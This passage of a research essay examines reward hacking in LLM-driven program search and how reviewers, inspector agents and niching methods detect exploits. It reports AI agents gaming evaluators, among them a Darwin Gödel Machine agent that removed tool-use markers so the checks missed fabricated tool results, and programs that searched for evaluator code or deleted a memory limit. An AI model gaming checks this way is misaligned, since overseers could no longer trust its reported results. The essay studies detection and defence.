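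Many program searches lose variety as they run. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) measured how similar new candidates were in searches on five tasks. In 12 simple search methods, the candidates grew more alike during a run. Rules that rejected near-duplicates generally increased variety. However, the measure compares the text of candidates, so it can't show whether the remaining variety included any honest solutions.

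A reviewer can confirm that an honest lineage survived only if they can already recognise one. If programs in every niche exploit the same loophole, a reviewer who sees ten different-looking programs with similar scores may mistake that agreement for evidence that the scores are legitimate.

### Choosing which solutions to read

A study of AlphaEvolve users suggests that reviewers look beyond the top score, but not always at other programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 experiments in three months. The interface gave them a sortable table of programs and each program's ancestry tree. Programs could exceed 1,000 lines, so the mathematicians relied mainly on the score chart and pictures of what the programs had constructed. One let a search run longer to see whether simpler solutions would emerge.

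Exploits were common in these experiments. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Another found a program that had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The study doesn't report how often comparing programs helped anyone catch an exploit.

A list ranked by score is a poor sample for this purpose because a successful exploit pushes honest solutions down the list. In the worst IBM run, a reviewer could have read the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs without finding an honest one. Reading one solution from each niche should work better. The table shows how many solutions a reviewer would have to read to find an honest one if every exploit outscored every honest solution.

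| Population of 100 | Ranked by score | Random sample, for a 95 per cent chance | One per niche, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 exploits in one niche, 17 honest solutions in another | 84 | 15 | 2 |
| 96 exploits in five niches, 4 honest solutions in a sixth | 97 | 52 | 6 |
| 83 exploits in ten niches, 17 honest solutions in another | 84 | 15 | 11 |
| 83 exploits and 17 honest solutions in the same niche | 84 | 15 | May never find one |

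The advantage over a random sample shrinks as exploits of a loophole fill more niches. In the third case, it would disappear if they filled 15 niches instead of ten.

When a niche contains both exploiting and honest programs, its best scorer will be an exploit, so a reviewer should also read a member chosen at random. This is impossible in a grid archive because each cell holds only one program.

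### Gaps in score

Exploiting and honest niches often settle at different scores, and the gap can help reveal an exploit. Sakarvadia and colleagues found an example in Cloudcast, a task in which programs plan cheap ways to send data between cloud providers. While reading the programs, they noticed that some didn't plan routes from the information provided. One instead searched the running code for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test many plans and keep the best.

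Genuine Cloudcast programs scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore filtered out programs that scored above 0.015.

This filter could also discard a real breakthrough. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars, so a score of 0.01 means a cost of $99 and 0.015 means about $66. The filter would reject any honest program that cut the cost by more than about a third. It would accept an exploit that cut the cost by 20 per cent, because its score would be only about 0.0125.

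The filter would be safe if someone could prove that no honest plan costs less than $66. Without such a proof, the threshold depends on the best honest programs found so far, so the filter could also catch an honest breakthrough that improves on them.

Honest solutions sometimes score far above existing methods. At 88 per cent compression, Poudel and colleagues' best honest cache program scored 84.6, compared with 69.2 for the strongest existing method they tested. A rule that rejected anything more than ten points above existing methods would have discarded it. It therefore makes more sense to use score gaps to choose which programs to read than to delete programs automatically.

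### Different outputs on the same inputs

A computer can run two programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs without knowing the right answers. Suppose an exploit and an honest program agree on every scored test, but the exploit gives a wrong output on 1 per cent of other inputs. Someone checking the exploit's outputs at random needs to check 299 for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If the honest program is available, the computer can run both on those 299 inputs, and the person has to check only the outputs that differ, about three on average.

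This saving is the strongest practical reason to keep an honest solution. The saving depends on the honest program being right on most inputs, since its errors would add to the differences that someone has to check.

Language models also seem to detect exploits better when they can compare several examples. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark of 517 simulated coding sessions, 268 with an exploit and 249 without. A language model wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. Deshpande and colleagues asked six models to find the exploits, showing them sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

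The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45 per cent on single sessions and 63 per cent on groups of sessions. Macro F1 averages how well a model identifies exploiting and honest sessions, counting both missed cases and false alarms, so it is not the percentage of exploits caught. Tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent on the full set of sessions.

All the models were also better at naming the type of exploit when 90 per cent of the group was honest than when 25 per cent was. In the two-peak example, fitness sharing leaves a population that is only 17 per cent honest, so a random group would be poorly suited to this kind of comparison. Taking one solution from each niche instead would make the group half honest.

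However, TRACE doesn't test comparison between rival solutions to one task, which coexistence would allow, because each session has its own scenario. The prompt may also explain part of the gain, because its instruction to compare several sessions and pick out the unusual ones makes little sense for a single session.

Reviewers can also group solutions after a search has finished. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a different method, also called TRACE, which measures how much reasoning effort a model puts into its answers. Clustering a dataset by this measure can reveal previously unknown loopholes. A reviewer could cluster logged solutions similarly, even if the search had no niches.

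### The edit at which the score jumped

An ancestry record stores each solution's parents and the changes made at each step. If the score jumped at one step, a reviewer can read that change instead of the whole program.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents (language models with tools for editing and running code) rewrite their own code, and an archive keeps earlier agents as possible parents. The agents sometimes made up the results of tools they had never used, and in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a run meant to fix this.

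To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the software add special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on average. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents because exploits were more frequent when agents could see it.

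Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. One replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking code could no longer detect made-up results. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without exploiting the check. Its lineage improved the logging and then tried several fixes, such as deleting made-up tool calls from the output.

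*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, says the traceable record of changes let the team catch the exploit quickly. It doesn't mention a comparison with agent 96, although both agents were in the archive. Their scores also differed by only the equivalent of one point on one of the three tasks.

Reading the change only helps someone who understands how the scoring works. A comment in agent 114's code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers. A reviewer who didn't know that the check depended on those markers could easily have mistaken this for routine tidying.

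Any search can keep an ancestry record, with or without niches, because ancestors that have left the population only need to be stored on disk. This record can be more useful for spotting an exploit than a surviving honest lineage. Comparing the five-character cache exploit with its parent would immediately show the missing code. The best honest program in that run came from another lineage, so comparing the exploit with that program would probably also show many unrelated differences.

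An honest improvement can also make the score jump, and an exploit that develops gradually may never cause a jump. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the share of software problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the progress to key changes, including a better tool for editing files. They also found that the final agent still did better than the original when both were switched to other language models, which supports their view that the gains were genuine.

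### Telling which solution is intended

Automated program repair is a good test of whether a reviewer can tell which solution is intended. Repair systems edit a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. *ComPass* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the original tests, and "overfitting" if it passes them but doesn't match the developer's intended fix. An overfitting patch is usually an exploit, because it passes only where the tests have gaps and doesn't fix the fault properly. All plausible patches pass the same tests, so a reviewer can't use their scores to tell which one is intended.

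*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,988 plausible patches, of which only 83 (about 4 per cent) were correct. Keeping many different plausible patches could therefore leave a reviewer with many exploits and few honest solutions to compare them with.

A study called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues also examine, compared 877 plausible patches with reference fixes on the same inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. The researchers checked a sample of 77 by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. In about two-thirds of the sample, they could see a difference but couldn't decide whether the patch was wrong, even with a reference fix, which someone comparing two evolved programs may not have.

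The comparison also missed some faults. The developers' full test suites rejected 68 of the 877 patches, and 23 of those had shown no suspicious difference from the reference fix.

Experts don't always agree on which patches are correct either. In another study that Wu and colleagues discuss, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements for each. All five judgements agreed for 118 patches, or 62 per cent.

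In the TRACE benchmark, models sometimes identified a solution as poor but attributed this to weak engineering rather than an exploit, even when they had other sessions for comparison.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a machine-learning method, deals with this problem by adding outside information. It first trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled ones, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. If every training photo of a cow also shows grass, for example, one classifier might recognise the cow and another the grass. A labelled photo of a cow on a beach would show which classifier to keep. The method performed substantially better on ambiguous data, but it requires some unlabelled data and the extra labels.

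Niches could similarly supply the rival solutions in evolutionary search, and a person could provide the right output for an input on which their outputs differ. This would work only if at least one solution were right and the person knew the answer.

Automatically generated tests have been a weak substitute for that person in program repair. On Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 repair tasks, generated tests in the best set-up failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59 per cent of tasks. They also classified all the other sampled patches correctly in only 9 per cent. In a different experiment, filtering patches with generated tests rejected four-fifths of those that would have passed the benchmark's own tests, and fewer than half of the accepted patches were successful.

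A reviewer who compared only the language model's answers would also wrongly prefer the cache exploit to an honest program, because the model answers better when it keeps every token.

### Exploits caught without a surviving honest lineage

In most cases with a known explanation, researchers caught the exploit by running an outside check or reading code, not by comparing it with a surviving honest lineage.

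| Exploit | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Radio receiver that passed as an oscillator | An oscilloscope and closer analysis |
| Program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions | A check that every transaction was scheduled |
| Cloudcast program that looked for the evaluator | Reading the code |
| Agent that removed the tool-use markers | The record of code changes |
| Faulty patches that passed their tests | Running the tests again, further tests and reference fixes |

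The transaction case counts especially strongly against the argument, because the check exposed the exploits even though the upper part of the archive held no honest programs for comparison. Cloudcast is a partial exception, because Sakarvadia and colleagues found the exploits by reading code but based their filter on a ceiling they got from honest programs.

Rerunning tests can also expose faults in the scoring itself. Wu and colleagues describe a 2015 audit that re-ran archived patches and found some that didn't pass the tests as intended. In one set-up, the patches modified the PHP interpreter, which runs PHP code and also helped to judge the tests. An auditor can find this kind of fault without a correct patch.

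Tasks outside the search provide another check. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search for better coding-agent software in which one version scored 100 on 30 security tasks, compared with a combined score of 46.7 for the original version. The researchers concluded that the perfect score was an artefact and now judge security on data that the search doesn't optimise. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and repeatedly found agents that had the search tasks' pattern of crashes hard-coded.

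Other systems look for exploits without using an honest rival, so they could work even if no honest lineage survived. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of exploits in programming tasks, combines hidden tests, language-model judges, a check for edited test files and human review. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a program-search system in which a separate agent reads each candidate's code after scoring.

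These examples weaken the case for coexistence, but they don't rule out a benefit. None of these projects tested whether reviewers catch more exploits when they can see honest solutions to the same task. Published cases also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, and comparing those with honest solutions might have exposed some of them.

A surviving honest solution would probably help most when an outside check exists but is slow. If verifying each output takes a person an hour, checking three differences takes three hours, while checking 299 random outputs takes more than seven working weeks. When a quick check can cover every solution, as in the transaction task, an honest lineage adds little to detection. When nobody knows the right answer, comparison can still reveal a difference, but the reviewer may not be able to tell which solution is the exploit.

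## Whether protection lets more exploits persist

A niching method that preserves an honest lineage for comparison also preserves exploits, and it may preserve more kinds of exploit than an ordinary search would.

### The case against niching

Niching methods can't distinguish exploits from honest solutions. This follows from the algorithms' rules, and researchers have also seen it in practice. Dharna and colleagues describe an archive search that filled up with cases that fooled only its own evaluator.

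Fitness sharing and NEAT also protect partly developed exploits, but deterministic crowding doesn't. The evidence for this is theoretical, because the experiments with islands and archives didn't track an exploit from a weak start to its full score.

Different exploits can also hold separate niches, and one exploit can hold many. Dharna and colleagues report an extreme case in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, sorts them by the skills they require, and tries to fill an archive with every combination of ten skills. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels them. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed skills as required, and the second model repeated them in its labels. Puzzles mislabelled this way filled most of the archive. The researchers stopped this by hiding the comments from the labelling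 model. There is less evidence that different exploits hold niches in the same population, although the formulas allow it.

If several exploits persist, closing one loophole leaves the others in place. Under fitness sharing, the remaining exploits also take over some of the population slots that the eliminated one leaves empty.

Finally, the rules allow exploits to move between niches through crossover, migration and shared prompts, but few studies have traced an exploit as it spread. This step also weakens the previous one, because if a single exploit enters every niche, closing its loophole removes it from all of them.

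### More kinds of exploit, fewer exploiting solutions

The main reply is that a search without niching may end up with only exploits. Niching can increase the number of different loopholes in use while reducing the share of the population that uses any loophole at all.

Suppose a population of 100 can contain three exploits, with fitness 5, 3.5 and 0.5, and an honest solution with fitness 1. Under plain selection, the exploit with fitness 5 takes over the whole population once the search finds it. Under fitness sharing with well-separated niches, each solution gets a share of the population in proportion to its fitness. The table shows the expected number of copies of each solution as the designer closes the loopholes, starting with the most valuable.

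| Loopholes closed | Exploit worth 5 | Exploit worth 3.5 | Exploit worth 0.5 | Honest solution worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| One | 0 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Before any repair, sharing raises the number of loopholes in use from one to three and lowers the proportion of the population that exploits them from 100 to 90 per cent. The ten honest solutions are fairly safe, because a random draw of parents would miss them all only about once in 38,000 generations. The weakest exploit would disappear by chance after about 170 generations on average, though mutation could produce it again.

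With plain selection, the designer would have to close only two loopholes. If the search restarts after each repair and finds every remaining peak, the exploit worth 3.5 takes over after the first repair and the honest solution takes over after the second. The exploit worth 0.5 never takes over. Sharing keeps this exploit in a third of the population after the second repair, which wastes a third of the search. However, the honest solution now scores highest, so a designer who takes the top scorer would still choose it.

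The reply also assumes that exploits would have taken over without niching. An ordinary search sometimes settles on the honest peak by chance before it finds the exploit. In this example, fitness sharing lowers the average proportion of exploiters only if fewer than one run in ten would have ended with an honest population without it. If exploits are hard to find, a method that searches widely and protects what it finds could let more of them persist.

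### Larger edits and more hacking

Some evidence suggests that variety encourages exploits. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used program-search systems to improve the performance of computer systems. They compared having a language model edit selected lines with having it rewrite the whole program. Full rewrites allow more varied programs, but they also led to more frequent and subtler hacking.

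In a task called Prism, programs had to place language models on graphics processors without exceeding the processors' memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the error and carried on as if there were no limit. In Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes for data. A rewritten program left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90 per cent.

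Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more structural variety. They also suggest first removing any code that the model doesn't need to change. They don't report how many exploits each kind of edit produced in this comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The limits on what the model could edit may matter more than the size of the edit. Restricting the model to small edits would have protected Prism's memory limit only because the designer could put that limit outside the editable part of the file. The five-character cache exploit shows that a tiny edit is enough to create an exploit when the software doesn't enforce such a limit.

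Edit size controls how far offspring can move from their parents, whereas niching controls which solutions survive afterwards. These results suggest that more varied offspring lead to more exploits, but they don't show that protecting niches has the same effect.

### When the designer closes a loophole

Closing a loophole changes the fitness function but not the population. If an honest lineage has survived, the search can continue from it. In the two-peak example under fitness sharing, if a repair reduces the exploits' fitness to zero, all the parents come from the 17 honest solutions, and the next generation is honest apart from new mutations.

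Under deterministic crowding without crossover, the honest lineages survive but can't replace the others. Each formerly exploiting lineage has to find a better solution through its own offspring. If the exploit came from one small change, reversing that change may be enough. Otherwise, most of the population may have to start its search again.

A partial repair achieves much less. Suppose the designer blocks the exploit worth 5 but misses a close variant worth 4.5. Under sharing, the expected number of honest solutions rises only from 17 to 18. The designer also has to rescore stored solutions, because otherwise an archive may keep an exploit in its cell based on the score it earned before the repair.

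If no honest lineage has survived, the search loses its progress but may still recover. Suppose the exploit has filled a TwoMax population with all-zero strings, and the repair gives every string on that side a score of zero. Selection no longer keeps the population at the exploit's peak, so random mutations gradually carry strings back to the middle, where they can start climbing the honest slope. This takes about as long as a new run, but it no longer requires a mutation that flips every bit at once.

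### Proofs about changing fitness functions

Sudholt reviews proofs about diversity when a fitness function changes over time. He notes that keeping solutions on several peaks generally makes it easy to find the best solution again after a different peak becomes the highest. But the proofs show that a niching method doesn't always keep the solutions needed for this.

One test function, Balance, splits a string in half. The string earns points for the ones before the first zero in its first half, and filling that half with ones solves the problem. It earns fewer points for the total number of ones in its second half. At regular intervals, this second rule reverses and rewards zeros.

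Balance also contains two traps, which a string enters when more than seven-eighths or fewer than one-eighth of the bits in its second half are ones. The traps resemble exploits because points for the first half suddenly count for much more there. But when the first half is nearly complete, the score in a trap drops to zero, which blocks the way to the solution.

If the rule changes rarely enough, the ordinary (μ+1) algorithm usually falls into a trap, because the second half is easier to improve than the first. Deterministic crowding also fails, because each of its independent lineages is likely to fall into a trap, leaving none to continue the search. Combining crowding with fitness sharing in a population of two succeeds with a probability of at least about one half, but can also get stuck permanently.

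A different rule allows only one string with each score. It solves Balance efficiently if the population is roughly as large as the number of bits. The population eventually holds a string for every possible score in the traps, so it accepts no more strings there, and another lineage can reach the solution. On TwoMax, the same rule has the worst guarantee of the methods compared. Balance is only a partial model of a repair because the changes never remove the traps.

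The second test function, Maze, shows how one surviving lineage can rescue the others. The best string moves one bit at a time along a path from all ones to all zeros. Before each move, the current best string and the previous one alternate as the highest scorer. A search that is on the older string when the alternation ends falls off the path, and the function leads it back to the start.

An algorithm that keeps only one parent usually loses the path, even if it produces many offspring at each step. An island model with one string per island succeeds with far fewer offspring per step, and the number of islands needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. If each island has an even chance of falling off the path in each of 100 phases, the chance that all of them fall off in the same phase at least once is about 9 per cent with 10 islands and about 0.01 per cent with 20.

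This depends on when the islands exchange strings. In the proof, they exchange them immediately after each change, when the islands still on the path score at least as well as the rest. Exchanges at other times may fail.

The timing of migration would also matter when the designer repairs the loophole. If the designer closes it and rescores every program before allowing migration, the islands will copy the best honest program, provided no other exploit outscores it. Migration before the repair spreads the exploit instead. In the FunSearch example, once the exploit has taken over all ten islands, a repair comes too late because no honest island is left to copy from.

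### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* often closed loopholes by trial and error. One said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes" and make the system search for what they intended. Before each search, a language-model critic checked the set-up for known patterns of exploitation. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the search.

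Participants often ran an exploratory experiment, watched its progress, and then started a modified version. They changed scores, added penalties or added separate checks to rule out invalid results. One participant's record shows a series of short experiments on one problem, then runs lasting several days.

These users had less need for a surviving honest population, because they often started a new experiment after changing the fitness function. They could still benefit from starting the next run with an honest program, and the interface was designed to let them carry over promising strategies this way. But a program saved on disk would work just as well as one still in the population.

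Their reports fit the claim that closing one loophole leaves others. They don't show that niching was responsible, because the study didn't record whether the next exploit was already in the population or appeared only after the repair. If it was already there, niching could even help, since a reviewer might find several loopholes in one run instead of one at a time.

### Vesper's inspector

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes how Vesper tries to keep exploits out of the breeding population. A coding agent modifies an existing program, and the fitness function scores the result. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If it flags an exploit, Vesper doesn't use that program as a parent.

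The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. Each set-up had two runs and a fixed token budget. The inspector flagged about 8 per cent of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex and none of those written by a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

Without the inspector, the system accepted scores above 10 billion from GPT-5.2-Codex's programs, although the best real packings score about 2.636. With the inspector, the highest accepted score was always realistic, but it could still have missed exploits with believable scores.

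Inspection didn't improve the best valid result. After the researchers discarded scores above 3, the runs with and without inspection both reached 2.63599. The paper's table doesn't support its claim that inspection helped the stronger model. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so Vesper produced about a quarter fewer programs. With the weaker model, the best score was lower with inspection than without it. These comparisons are weak because each is based on two runs, and an exploit scoring below 3 could count as valid in the set-ups without inspection.

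The flagged share rose to 16.6 per cent when the agents could read a shared history of the search. Exploits may have spread through this history, but the paper also says that Vesper adds only programs that pass inspection. If so, the agents could have copied only exploits that the inspector had missed. Because the paper doesn't trace where the ideas came from, we can't tell from two runs whether copying caused the increase.

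Vesper's settings give a missed exploit plenty of chances to spread. Vesper keeps up to five programs on each of five islands and chooses 70 per cent of parents from the top-scoring 20 per cent. If it applies this rule within each island, an exploit that ranks first on a full island supplies 70 per cent of that island's parents. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the top programs to neighbouring islands in a ring. An exploit that keeps ranking first could reach all five islands after two rounds of copying.

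### Missed exploits and false alarms

The paper doesn't measure how often the inspector misses exploits. Under the fitness sharing formula, the two-peak example has about 83 exploits and 17 honest solutions. If a similar inspector caught 90 per cent of those exploits, about 8 exploits and all 17 honest solutions would remain as possible parents.

Deleting the flagged exploits before calculating niche counts has almost no effect on the next generation. The 8 remaining exploits share the total fitness of 5 that all 83 would have shared, so they still supply 83 per cent of parents. To eliminate the exploit, the inspector would have to catch every copy in one generation, which would happen about once in 6,000 generations.

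The designer can avoid this by counting flagged exploits as neighbours but not letting them breed. The exploits that the inspector misses then have the low shared fitness of a crowded niche. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the inspector judges each program independently and never flags an honest one.

| Exploits caught | Exploiting share of new candidates if flagged ones don't count | If flagged ones still count |
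|---|---|---|
| None | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 83 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 83 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 83 per cent, with a 43 per cent chance per generation of losing the niche | 5 per cent |

In practice, the inspector's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misses one exploit, it will probably miss that exploit's offspring too, because their code is similar. Selection then favours exploits that the inspector can't recognise. Niching would protect each unrecognised kind in its own niche, and inspection would not reduce it under either counting rule.

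Inspection works better with deterministic crowding. A flagged offspring can't replace its parent, so the lineage stays honest. In the earlier example with 40 honest lineages, an inspector that had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each exploit would cut the chance of an exploit getting through from 1 per cent per offspring to 0.1 per cent. After each lineage had produced 200 offspring, about 33 lineages would still be honest instead of 5. But inspection would only delay the takeover, and after 1,000 offspring per lineage about 15 would remain honest.

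False alarms matter most for small honest niches. In the earlier fitness-sharing example with five exploit peaks, the honest niche lasts about 50 generations on average. If the inspector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of honest solutions and the exploit niches kept their share of parents, the honest niche would last about 23 generations. Under crowding, an occasional false alarm removes only one offspring, because the honest parent stays. If the inspector always mistook an unusual honest design for an exploit, that design could never breed under either method.

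Vesper's false-alarm rate may be low. Its inspector flagged none of the roughly 376 programs that the weaker model wrote across four runs, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged even 2 per cent of such programs. The stronger model's programs may be harder to judge.

Barring a program also discards any useful code it contains. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving failed programs low scores or repairing them. In one of their searches, a program timed out after 600 seconds, but the repaired version ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run. A similar repair could turn some exploits into honest solutions. The better of the two cache exploits that Poudel and colleagues corrected might have been worth keeping as a parent.
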